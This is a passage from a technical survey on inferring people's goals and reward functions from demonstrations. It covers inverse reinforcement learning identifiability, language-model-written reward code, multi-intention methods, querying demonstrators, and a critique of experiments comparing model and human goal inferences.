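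Zhou and Small also trained a network to write an instruction for a given path, which is itself a way of inferring a goal. They added these instructions to the training data and judged them by how well the robot then navigated. When they paired the generated instructions only with examples of good behaviour, the scoring network learned to recognise them and gave high rewards whatever the robot did. They fixed this by pairing generated instructions with bad examples as well.

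Neither system provides a calibrated posterior, in which goals given a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. GoalNet chooses the highest-scoring proposition at each step and doesn't output a probability for the whole goal. If an instruction left open whether someone wanted tea or coffee, the network would pick one without signaling that a robot should ask which. With Bayes' rule, an observer can change the prior when he learns something new about a person, but neither system allows this. Both systems also need an instruction to choose what to do, so they don't help an observer who has only seen someone act.

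### Goals that people write as games

People's goals are not limited to objects and propositions. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a program. One part of the program specifies what should happen and in what order, and another specifies how to score it. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

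Of the 126 structures in the games' programs, the five most common account for nearly half of all uses, while 63 appear only once. A search that tries familiar structures first should therefore find many goals quickly, but it will have trouble with goals that contain new structures.

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games. It learns to score real games above copies with randomly rewritten parts, then repeatedly mutates games and keeps the highest-scoring one of each type. They asked 100 people to rate the results on seven qualities, such as how fun and human-like they were. When the program's games were of a type that people had also invented, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of real games. Games of new types were harder to understand and seemed less human-like. Such a generator could propose candidate goals for a method that infers goals from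 behaviour, although the program itself does not observe anyone's behaviour and its scores are not probabilities.

*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, by Davidson, Todd and colleagues, took a first step towards this. Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball past obstacles, and demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. The researchers simulated all 36,000 possible shots (100 strengths at each of 360 angles) and scored them with each goal's program. They averaged the scores of neighbouring shots, so that a near miss still counts as evidence, and used a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. To infer a goal, they multiplied the probabilities of the demonstrated shots under each candidate goal.

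The method had to pick the true goal from two to eight goals that people had invented for the same level. It did better than chance for every number of goals and on every level. But each shot was weak evidence. On goals held out from the fitting, the average log-likelihood implies that a typical shot was only about 2.4 times as probable as under random shooting. The researchers had also removed 40 goals that had too few demonstrations or at most one shot with a non-zero score. The true goal was always among the choices, so the experiment tested only how well the method scores candidate goals. The researchers leave the search for candidates to future work.

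### Reward code from a language model

Language models can now write candidate programs. Some systems start from a goal that the user has put into words, so they don't have to infer it. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model turns a request, such as potting a particular billiard ball without touching a cushion, into a reward program. If the program fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again. Partial success earns a reward equal to the share of conditions that are true. If the program for this shot has one condition for the pocket and one for the cushion, a ball that never moves earns half the reward because it hasn't touched a cushion.

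Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have the language model work from demonstrations instead, without a description of the task or its true reward. The method works as follows:

1. Show the language model some demonstrations and ask it for several reward functions in Python.
2. Score each function by how well it separates states in the demonstrations from states that a random agent visited.
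3. Pick functions to improve, favouring those with high scores. Show the model their code and some states they got wrong, and ask for new versions.
4. Keep the best functions and repeat.
5. Train an agent on the best function, add the states it visits to the negative examples, and start improving the functions again.

The score is the average of ln D over the demonstrated states plus the average of ln(1 − D) over the negative ones, where D = exp(r)/(exp(r) + π), r is the reward for a state and π is the probability of the action taken there. Suppose π is 0.5, a demonstration ends with tea and a scone, and the only negative example is a state with no food or drink. One reward function gives 2 for having a scone and −2 otherwise, while another gives 2 for having a scone with a drink and −2 otherwise. Both score about −0.3, so the scores give no basis for preferring the function that requires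 a drink.

The fifth step can fix this. An agent trained on the first function fetches only a scone, which adds "scone, no drink" to the negative examples. The first function's score then falls to about −1.6, while the second's stays at −0.3. The language model also receives the state that the first function got wrong.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on simulated robots that learn to move, mazes with various tasks, and an Android phone interface. They report that it recovered accurate rewards from few demonstrations. For the mazes, it received eight demonstrations and eight negative examples per task. On two of the four robot tasks, agents trained on GRACE's rewards came close to agents trained on the true reward, and on the other two they fell further short. They did better than an established imitation method, which used 200 demonstrations, on three of the robot tasks and worse on the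 fourth, but most of these differences are uncertain because results varied so much between runs. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the language model to produce each reward.

The robot tasks provide little evidence about inferring goals with alternatives, parts and order. Their reward code has also been public for years, so a language model may have memorized some of it. To reduce this risk in the mazes, Sapora and colleagues added three levels of their own.

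Each reward function GRACE writes takes a single state, so it is Markov and can't express order unless the state records what happened earlier. A better language model wouldn't remove this limit. GRACE also returns only the highest-scoring function, so the observer doesn't learn whether a function with a different meaning scored almost as well.

### When nobody proposes the right goal

All these methods can miss the right goal because they never generate it. The goal then gets zero probability, like any goal outside the hypothesis space, and evidence can't make up for that as it can for a low prior.

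In the block-stacking experiment, for example, an agent was spelling "chump", but its moves also suggested "jump" and "hump". The method that scored every word gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions. Most people did not think of it until the twelfth and last action, which was also when the proposal method with N = 2 first proposed it.

Drawing more proposals helps if the right goal has some chance of coming up. Suppose that chance is 1% on each draw. An observer who draws two proposals after each of 12 actions misses the goal in 79% of runs, while one who draws 50 after each action misses it in 0.2%. If the chance is zero, for example because the goal involves milk and the language has no word for it, more draws don't help.

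The observer can't detect the problem from the posterior alone, because the probabilities of the proposed goals always add up to 1. One remedy is to add a "something else" hypothesis, under which every move is equally probable. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of 1%, and the demonstrator then takes three steps that each have probability 0.06 under the best proposed goal and 0.25 under "something else". The probability of "something else" rises to 42%, which is a good reason to look for more goals. It can also rise because the demonstrator is careless, so the observer should check whether the surprising steps lead somewhere in particular.

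He can also test the search separately from the scoring. He writes down a few plausible goals and scores them against the demonstrations. If one of them scores higher than the goal the method returned, the search missed it. Before using the method on real people, he can simulate demonstrators with known goals, some of them unusual, and count how often the true goal appears among the proposals. Repeating the search with different random draws is less informative, since every run may miss the same goals.

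The hypothesis of "something else" doesn't help when a wrong goal fits well. Suppose she wants A and B in any order, but the search proposes only "A then B". If she happens to visit A first on every morning the observer watches, none of her steps will look surprising. He will notice that "A and B" also fits only if he thinks of it himself.

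## When several goals still fit the demonstrations

A woman who wants tea or coffee has one goal that she can fulfil in two ways. A woman who fetches A and then C may want them in that order or in any order, so two goals fit what she did. People call both situations "non-unique", but the observer is unsure of the goal only in the second. If he wrote his doubt down as the goal "(A then C) or (A and C)", it would have the same intentions as "A and C", which already allows A then C. He would have decided without evidence that the order doesn't matter.

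### Two rewards that predict the same behaviour

More demonstrations do not always remove the observer's doubt. Suppose a woman is in either the hall or the kitchen and can stay or switch rooms at each step. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two rewards she might have.

| Step | Likes being in the kitchen | Likes arriving, hates leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
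| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 |
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 |

If she likes being in the kitchen, staying there for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving for one step and coming back is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she likes arriving, staying is worth 0, and leaving and coming back is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. Staying is better by 1 under either reward. In the hall, under either reward, going to the kitchen at once is worth 10 and waiting one step is worth 9. The softmax depends only on these differences. With τ = 1, she makes the better choice with probability 0.73 under either reward, so no number of demonstrations in this home can tell the two rewards apart.

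Potential shaping produces such pairs. It assigns each room an arbitrary number, here 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. It then changes the reward for each step by adding 0.9 times the number of the room where the step ends and subtracting the number of the room where it begins. Along any path these adjustments cancel, except for the number of the starting room, which she can no longer change.

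Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains for a demonstrator who maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness. The observer can assign each state any value he likes, meaning the total she expects from there on. For each assignment, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

reward(s, a) = v(s) + τ ln π(a | s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

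Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n rewards free. The two rooms have four rewards, and even perfect data fix only two of them.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of analysis to other demonstrators and other data. A demonstrator who never makes a mistake leaves more goals possible than a softmax one, because her behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. An observer therefore can't tell a kitchen worth 1 per step from one worth 100. A softmax demonstrator's mistakes reveal the size of the difference, provided the observer knows τ.

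Goals can also be hard to tell apart when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shop has milk on half of all days, and a woman either goes there or stays at home. She may value the milk at 10, or she may value the trip at 5 whether or not she finds milk. Either way, a trip is worth 5 on average, so she goes equally often.

### When the difference matters

Whether the ambiguity is harmful depends on how the observer will use the reward. A robot that only has to act well in the same two rooms can use either kitchen reward, because both lead to the same plan. But if the shop stops selling milk, a robot that has learned "the trip is worth 5" will keep going there. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward may depend on where an action leads, then wherever the chances of an action's outcomes change, the old demonstrations do not limit the average reward that a learned function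 assigns in the new environment.

A change of circumstances can also help the observer. Suppose the woman's discount factor falls to 0.5, perhaps because a phone call may interrupt her at any moment. Going to the kitchen immediately instead of one step later is then better by 1 if she likes being there, and by 5 if she likes arriving. She goes immediately with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so a few days of observation are enough to tell the rewards apart. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, normally determines it up to an added constant. But if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

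In their result, the reward depends on the state and the action, such as pushing the kitchen door, and not on where the action leads. If the woman is rewarded for pushing the door, locking it distinguishes the two rewards. But if she is rewarded for entering the kitchen, a new floor plan will not distinguish them, because potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor.

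The observer can also watch her just before she leaves for work. With one step left, no later rewards matter, and going from the hall to the kitchen is worth either 1 or 10. Cao and colleagues show that a known end can determine a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, if her possible paths are varied enough. The row of three squares doesn't meet this condition, because she moves at every step and so is in the hall every other step whatever she does. Nobody can therefore learn whether she likes the hall better than the rooms.

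A language such as Act avoids the puzzle about the kitchen because it cannot express a reward for arriving combined with a penalty for leaving. The language excludes this rival explanation by assumption, without evidence against it. Act still leaves some ambiguities, such as the one about A and C, but the observer can often resolve them by choosing when and where to watch.

### Choosing a situation that separates goals

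When A and C were equally easy to fetch first, each morning that the woman went to A first favoured "A then C" over "A and C" by 2 to 1. This ratio changes if one order takes more effort.

Let c(A) be the cost of fetching both with A first, and c(C) the cost with C first. Under "A then C" she always goes to A first. Under "A and C", the softmax that Velez-Ginorio uses gives A first the probability

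exp(−c(A)/τ) / (exp(−c(A)/τ) + exp(−c(C)/τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp((c(A) − c(C))/τ))

Dividing 1 by this probability gives the odds in favour of the fixed order:

1 + exp(extra cost / τ)

The extra cost is c(A) − c(C), which is negative if doing A first has the lower cost. The table shows the odds from one morning and how many such mornings are needed to reach 20 to 1, before applying the prior.

| Extra cost of going to A first | Odds, τ = 1 | Mornings | Odds, τ = 4 | Mornings |
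|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.14 | 24 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 56 | 1 | 3.7 | 3 |

If A is on the way to C, a demonstrator who visits A first gives almost no evidence that her goal requires that order, because she would probably have done so anyway. If she walks past C to fetch A and then comes back, two mornings of this are stronger evidence than three weeks in which A was on the way. The choice of situation matters less when the demonstrator is careless, because she often takes the longer route for no reason.

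The situation in which going to A first costs more is also the best one for discovering that she does not care about the order. If A first costs 2 more and τ is 1, a woman who wants both in any order will go to C first with probability 0.88, and doing so immediately rules out "A then C". If A first costs 2 less, that probability is only 0.12, and the observer may wait more than a week to see her go to C first. An observer who can rearrange the kitchen should therefore put C next to the door.

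### Either drink, or a different drink each day

Suppose A and B are equally far away, and over a month a woman visits each about half the time. She may want "A or B" every day and pick at random. She may want only A on some days and only B on the others. Or the observer may be watching two people without realising it. A robot should respond differently in each case. If she wants either, it can bring whichever is nearer. If her goal changes, it has to find out what she wants today. If there are two people, it has to find out who is asking.

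More days like these can't distinguish between the explanations, so the table shows, for τ = 1, what happens when the observer changes the situation. The table also includes a woman who prefers A by 4 units of reward but will accept B.

| Explanation | A is 2 steps nearer | B is 2 steps nearer | Nobody can reach A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A or B every day | A on 88% of days | A on 12% | B every day |
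| Wants only A on half the days, only B on the rest | A on 50% | A on 50% | B on half the days, otherwise nothing |
| Two people, one wanting A and one B | Each keeps to one place | Each keeps to one place | One goes to B, the other gets nothing |
| Prefers A, accepts B | A on 99.8% | A on 88% | B every day |

Distance affects her choice only if she is willing to take either A or B. Suppose A is nearer for ten days and she visits it on nine of them, then B is nearer for ten days and she visits it on nine. These visits are about 1,500 times as probable if her goal is "A or B" as they are if her goal switches at random between A and B, with equal chances of each. The first ten days alone would not be enough to show that she accepts either, because she would behave in much the same way if she wanted A on 90% of days.

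Blocking A is a more direct test. If she is happy with either A or B, she goes to B every time. If she wants only A on half the days, she goes to B with probability one half, so each visit to B favours "A or B" by 2 to 1, and five in a row favour it by 32 to 1. If she goes home with nothing or waits by the closed door, she probably wanted only A that day.

The test can mislead if the blockage changes her mind. A woman who came for A and finds it shut may settle for B, and she then looks like someone who had no preference. The observer can detect this by also watching her when A is open but further away. If she makes the longer trip on some days, A and B were not simply interchangeable to her.

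Velez-Ginorio showed people two-day scenes but assumed that the agent's desire stayed the same. He left out pairs in which the agent went to the furthest object on one day and a nearer one on the next, because they violated his principle of rational action. Those are the pairs that would suggest a changed goal. If B is four steps nearer than A, a trip to A followed by a trip to B has a probability of 0.018 under the goal "A or B" and 0.25 under a goal that changes at random. The experiment therefore could not show whether people distinguish a fixed "A or B" goal from a changing one.

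### Sorting demonstrations by goal

A separate line of work assumes from the start that the demonstrations come from several goals and tries to sort them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for finding groups in unlabelled data. ("Intention" here means a separate reward function, not one of the sequences that fulfil an Act expression.) It works as follows:

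1. Choose a number of groups and guess a reward for each group and its share of the demonstrations.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that each demonstration belongs to each group.
3. Fit each group's reward again with an ordinary IRL method, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging there, and update the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

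In the kitchen grid, suppose the current guess is that there are two groups of equal size, one that wants tea and one that wants coffee. A path that goes right and then down has a 0.88 probability of belonging to the coffee group, so in the next round it counts as 0.88 of a coffee demonstration and 0.12 of a tea demonstration.

EM can settle on a poor grouping if it starts from a bad guess. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start it from groups of demonstrations that have similar features. Choosing the number of groups is another difficulty. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a prior that does not fix this number in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses such a prior, which favours larger groups much as the forest prior for subtasks favours larger trees.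 For example, if the groups have seven and three members and a new group has a weight of 1, the next demonstration starts a new group with probability 1/11, before the observer looks at its contents.

These methods treat each demonstration as the product of one goal, but *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lets a demonstrator switch between rewards along the way, with fixed transition probabilities. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) covers both one expert with different tasks and several experts with the same task, and represents the difference in the prior. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for multiple intentions still need a discrete list of states. The paper cites an application that sorted students by learning behaviour using 17 discrete features.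 *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* represents the rewards with neural networks instead, though its tests were on simulated benchmarks.

Suppose a woman wants "A or B", and an observer uses a method that groups demonstrations and infers a reward for each group. The method may produce one group for A and one for B, leading the observer to conclude that her goal changes. When A and B are equally far away, a single group whose reward covers both places fits just as well, so the result depends on the starting guess or the prior on the number of groups. A good fit with two groups is therefore not evidence of two goals. The observer has to include "A or B" as a candidate goal and compare it with the two-goal explanation on days when the distances differ.

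### Asking the demonstrator

Asking is often quicker than rearranging the kitchen. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot starts with two demonstrations, then performs the task in a way it is unsure about and asks whether the result is acceptable. The robot adds up the probabilities of all the formulas that a performance would satisfy and picks the performance whose total is closest to one half. If the answers are reliable, the robot learns most from asking about this performance.

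Suppose the robot is 70% sure that it only has to put out the bowl, and 30% sure that it must put out the plate before the bowl. Both formulas allow placing the plate and then the bowl, and both forbid placing the fork, so asking about either would teach the robot nothing. Placing only the bowl is acceptable with probability 0.7, because only the first formula allows it. Asking about that would tell the robot which formula is right.

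The same rule works for A and C. After one morning in the worked example, the probabilities were 55% for "A then C", 27% for "A and C" and 18% for "(A or B) then C". The woman would accept C and then A with probability 0.27, and B and then C with probability 0.18, so the robot should try fetching C and then A. If she accepts it, only "A and C" is left. If she rejects it, "A then C" rises to 76%, and one more question, about B, decides between that goal and "(A or B) then C". Watching ten identical mornings would have raised "A then C" only to about 90%.

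Shah and colleagues tested their method with simulated teachers and up to six questions, running 200 tasks for each number of questions. The method recovered the true formula better than learning from the same number of performances, whether those were all demonstrations or two demonstrations plus random trials. A robot that learned only from demonstrations was about as confident but more often wrong. The researchers suspect that repeated, identical demonstrations made coincidences look like rules.

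They then asked 27 people to teach a robot arm to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. In one task, all five pieces had to go on the table, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the other, the bowl had to follow the dinner plate, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

| | All five pieces | Optional and forbidden pieces |
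|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 6 |
| Most probable formula exactly right | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median similarity to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The robot never set the table wrongly in three test runs per person, even though its most probable formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 people. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few for a thorough test, and a robot that follows unnecessary rules would also pass. The study had no group that gave five demonstrations instead of answering questions, so only the simulations support the claim that questions helped.

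Asking a question can sometimes distinguish between goals that no demonstration can tell apart. The observer could ask the woman in the two rooms to compare one step of staying in the kitchen with one step of staying in the hall. If she likes being in the kitchen, she will usually choose the kitchen, but if she only likes arriving, she will value the two equally. The question has to compare fragments of behavior like these, because potential shaping doesn't affect how she compares whole histories with the same start. Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones. If someone always names the better option, the observer learns only how she ranks the options. If she errs more often when the options are close in value, and her errors follow the softmax, the observer can also learn how far apart the options are, given enough answers.

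### Demonstrating in order to teach

A demonstrator who knows that someone is learning from her can choose her demonstrations. She can teach "A and C" by fetching A first one day and C first the next, and "A then C" by starting beside C and walking past it to A. The operator who let the robot get wet before drying it off was teaching this way.

If she is teaching, the observer should read her actions differently. Suppose that if she wanted A and C in any order, she would deliberately vary the order on the second day with probability 0.9. If she goes to A first again, the odds in favour of "A then C" are 10 to 1 (1 to 0.1), instead of the usual 2 to 1 when A and C are equally far away. But if she was only making breakfast, not teaching, an observer who uses the higher figure will be too sure that the order matters.

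### Acting before the goal is settled

A robot can sometimes act without knowing which goal is right. In the example with A and C, fetching A and then C satisfies "A then C", "A and C" and "(A or B) then C". The robot can do that on the second morning without choosing among the three goals.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, studied how a robot should plan when it has a probability for each of several LTL formulas. Their program is in effect one large reward machine that tracks progress on all the formulas at once and gives a reward at the end. They propose four criteria for that reward, counting a satisfied formula as 1 and a violated one as −1.

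- **Most likely:** satisfy the formula with the highest probability and ignore the others.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** maximise the total after weighting each formula by its probability.
- **Chance constrained:** choose a tolerated risk δ, keep the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and weight those by probability.

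In decision theory, "minimax regret" usually means limiting the worst possible loss from a wrong choice. The criterion here is an average.

In one case, the robot has to visit a place but does not know which. The probabilities are 0.4 for the first place, 0.35 for the second and 0.25 for the third. No formula forbids extra visits, so visiting all three places satisfies every formula, and both maximum coverage and minimum regret lead to that plan. The most-likely criterion requires only the first place. With δ at 0.3, the chance constraint keeps only the first two formulas, whose probabilities add up to 0.75.

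Shah and colleagues also tried the criteria on setting a dinner table with eight pieces, a task with 6,720 correct orders. From 30 demonstrations, the earlier inference method had produced 25 candidate formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The results table covers 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States needed to track them | Runs that broke a true rule | Different orders used |
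|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot broke a rule in about half of the runs, as one would expect if it ordered one pair at random. Adding two more formulas almost eliminated the problem. With all 25 formulas, the robot made the fewest mistakes but used less than a third of the correct orders, because it also obeyed rules found only in improbable formulas. This caution does no harm when setting the dinner table, but it would slow the robot down in tasks where a restricted order takes longer, and none of the four criteria includes that lost time.

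### When no plan suits every goal

Goals that contain prohibitions can conflict. Suppose the woman wants a cup of tea, and the probability is 0.8 that she wants milk in it, 0.15 that she wants sugar and no milk, and 0.05 that she wants lemon and no milk. No cup can satisfy all three goals. Another of the paper's cases has the same structure.

Under maximum coverage, the robot serves tea with sugar and lemon because that satisfies two of the three formulas, although the probability that it is right is only 0.2. Under minimum regret, it adds milk, for a score of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas that come from different experts and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. Maximum coverage is especially unsuitable for inferred goals because it depends on how many formulas are on the list. If a search returns the same improbable goal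 written in three different ways, that goal is counted three times.

The chance constraint also limits only the probability of the formulas it drops, so the robot's chance of being wrong can still exceed δ. With δ at 0.1, the constraint keeps both milk and sugar, because milk's probability of 0.8 is below the required 0.9. The two conflict, so the robot chooses milk as the more probable and is wrong with probability 0.2, twice the intended limit.

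In such a case the robot should consider asking first. Suppose a spoiled cup is as bad for the woman as taking ten steps, and a question is as bad as taking one. Adding milk without asking then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10, or 2 steps, which is more than the loss from a question, so asking is worthwhile. If a spoiled cup is only as bad as four steps, the expected loss falls to 0.8 steps, and the robot should add the milk without asking.

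This calculation can give a different answer from the rule of asking about whatever is most uncertain. The order of A and C is doubtful, but fetching A first satisfies every remaining goal, so asking about the order gains nothing unless fetching C first would take fewer steps. If it would save two steps, knowing whether the woman accepts that order saves 0.54 steps per morning on average, because there is a 27% chance that she does. If answering the question is as much of a burden to her as five steps, the expected savings outweigh that burden after ten mornings.

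## Checking the assumptions

A woman wants A and C in either order, but she habitually goes to A first. An observer who watches her for ten mornings infers that she wants "A then C". Researchers test such inferences in four ways, and this incorrect inference could pass three of them.

The first test is to ask other people what they would infer. They see the same ten mornings, so they would probably also conclude that the order matters. Agreement with observers shows that a method infers the same goals that people do, but both can be wrong.

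Researchers can also test whether the method recovers a goal they already know, usually that of a simulated demonstrator. This can expose a faulty search or score, but it tests an assumption about people only if some of the simulated demonstrators violate that assumption. If the simulated women choose afresh each morning, for example, the method will easily recover "A and C" because none of them has a habit. This limitation matters because real demonstrations differ detectably from those generated with the standard models, according to evidence cited in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022).

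Researchers can also withhold the data from some mornings and test whether the method predicts them. In this example, it correctly predicts that A comes first. This shows that the method has found a regularity, but a goal, a habit or the layout of a kitchen can each produce it.

The last test is to have a robot act on the inferred goal in a changed world. In a kitchen where C is next to the door, a robot that has learned "A then C" walks past C to fetch A. If A is late, the robot makes her wait for C as well. This test comes closest to showing what the observer wants to know, but it covers only the changes that somebody tried. Removing a charging tile exposed the faulty reward in the lava example, but a different change might not have.

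### Three experiments with observers

The main evidence for the And, Or and Then method is of the first kind. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues recruited 33 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Each person saw 19 pictures of an agent's path on a map with three places to visit. Eight pictures showed one day and eleven showed two. Each picture came with three candidate goals in plain English, which people rated from 0 ("definitely not") to 10 ("definitely").

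The method's probabilities correlated with the ratings at 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.95. The simpler version, which ignores walking costs and checks only whether a path fulfils a goal, reached 0.80. The interval for the difference ran from 0.009 to 0.18, so walking costs probably help explain people's judgments, but perhaps only a little. When the agent visited A and then C, people rated "A then C" above "A and C", and they became more certain that the order mattered after seeing the same path on two days. The full method shifts in the same way, which the simpler version cannot do.

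In his 2021 thesis, Velez-Ginorio reports what appears to be the same experiment, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.71, and adds two more. One used unfinished paths, which stopped a third, half or two thirds of the way to the last place. Half of the maps had a wall in the middle. The simpler version would have given every goal a likelihood of 0 until the agent arrived, so he built a new comparison method. It rules out goals that the visits so far contradict, but otherwise assumes a very high τ, so it hardly uses the direction the agent is walking in. In one picture, the agent has visited B and is heading for C. People and the full method rated "B then A" very unlikely, while the comparison method still gave it a high rating.

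In the other new experiment, people watched a worker move between three machines and inferred how to maintain the factory. Some pictures showed two rooms with the machines in different positions. In one of them, the worker took a longer route to reach machine B first, which suggests that the procedure requires that order.

| Experiment | People | Pictures | Full method | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
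| Complete paths, 2017 paper | 33 | 19 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Complete paths, 2021 thesis | 33 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unfinished paths | 30 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Factory procedures | 30 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

### What the correlations leave out

For the experiment with complete paths, the researchers listed every efficient path to one, two or three places and then thinned out the list. Since the paths didn't come from a demonstrator pursuing a goal, there was no right answer, and the ratings cannot show whether people's inferences or the method's inferences were correct.

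The candidate goals also came from the models. The 2017 paper describes them as the full method's top three. But the thesis says Velez-Ginorio pooled the top three from both models, removed duplicates and kept the three with the highest probability, to avoid choosing candidates that favoured his method. This is fairer, though a model that spreads its probability over many goals will still supply fewer candidates. Under either procedure, the experiment would have missed a goal that most people thought of but neither model ranked highly. The wording of the candidates is less of a worry, because two coders who had not seen the original expressions translated the English back into them without a mistake.

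For the two-day pictures, the researchers started with 27 pairs of paths. They removed five because they were rotations or mirror images of others, and two because only one goal could explain them, leaving nothing to compare. They then put one of those two back to show that the method could handle it. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers also dropped ten pairs for violating rational action, including the ones that suggest a changed goal. Those ten made up more than a third of the set and would have been a harder test of the method.

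In the experiment with unfinished paths, Velez-Ginorio used only stopping points that changed his method's predictions, and chose the earliest when there were several. This kept the set small and gave people less information. He also used only maps where the wall changed the method's top three goals. Choosing pictures for which a model makes a definite prediction is good practice, but pictures for which the model and a strong rival make different predictions would be more informative.

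None of the competing models was strong. The one in the first experiment has a clear purpose, which is to isolate what including the effort of walking adds. The one in the other two experiments mostly leaves out direction and distance, so its poor results mainly show that people notice them. A better comparison for unfinished paths would be Baker and colleagues' crude rule, which uses only the latest move and correlated at 0.96 with people's judgments during a path in their maze. That rule might account for much of the 0.96 correlation here.

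A correlation also doesn't measure how high the ratings are. Suppose the method gives three goals probabilities of 55%, 27% and 18%. Ratings of 7.5, 4.7 and 3.8 would correlate perfectly with these, but so would ratings of 9.55, 9.27 and 9.18, which would mean that people were almost certain of all three goals. The difference matters if a robot is supposed to ask whenever it is uncertain.

The experiments therefore support the claim that, when inferring goals, people consider detours, simplicity and the other ways someone could have fulfilled a goal. But Velez-Ginorio calls his grid a simplistic stand-in for real decisions, and doubts that behaviour alone can reveal the mechanism behind people's inferences.

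### A habit that looks like a rule

The example of the woman who goes to A first shows how wrong an inference can be when an assumption fails. Suppose A and C are equally convenient to fetch first, and the observer compares only "A then C" and "A and C", with equal priors. If the observer assumes she chooses afresh every day, ten mornings that all start with A have probability (1/2)^10 under "A and C" and 1 under "A then C", so the odds in favour of "A then C" are 1,024 to 1.

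Suppose that on 80% of mornings she repeats the previous day's order without thinking, and otherwise chooses at random. The probability that she uses the same order as the day before is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Under "A and C", the probability that all ten mornings start with A is then 0.5 × 0.9^9, or 0.19, and the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

| Mornings on which she acts from habit | Probability that she repeats yesterday's order | Probability of "A then C" after ten mornings |
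|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 84% |
| 95% | 0.975 | 72% |
| All | 1 | 67% |

In the last row, only the first morning counts as evidence. The observer seldom knows which row applies to the demonstrator, and can't find out by watching more mornings of the same kind, because a strict rule and a strong habit look alike.

Moving C next to the door helps only partly, because the woman may keep going to A first out of habit. Suppose going to A first takes two extra steps and τ is 1. If she does not mind the order, she goes to C first with probability 0.88 on mornings when she thinks about it. If she thinks about it on only one morning in five, the probability that she goes to C first is 0.18 on the first morning and 0.86 on at least one of the first ten. In someone else's kitchen with the same distances, she has no routine to repeat, so the probability is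 0.88 on the first morning, about the same as over ten mornings at home.

### Six more assumptions

The method assumes that the goal stays the same from day to day. Suppose a woman visits A on ten days and B on ten days, and both are equally far away. Under the goal "A or B", every order of these visits is equally probable, so the posterior is the same even if all the visits to A came first. The observer should therefore check the dates. If she chose at random each day, ten visits to each place would fall into two unbroken blocks only about once in 92,000 times. Such a split suggests that her goal changed halfway, or that she has a habit. The observer can then infer a goal from each half.

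Velez-Ginorio assumes that alternatives are equally rewarding, so only cost decides between two ways of fulfilling a goal. Suppose a woman accepts either A or B but prefers A by 4 units of reward. At equal distances and with τ at 1, there is an 83% chance that she visits only A for ten days. If she does, an observer who assumes equal rewards and sets λ to 0.5 will favour "A" over "A or B" by about 2,800 to 1, and a robot acting on this inference will bring her nothing when A has run out. The observer can check the assumption by moving B closer until she chooses A and B equally often. The difference in walking distance then measures her preference for A in steps, and the observer doesn't need to know τ.

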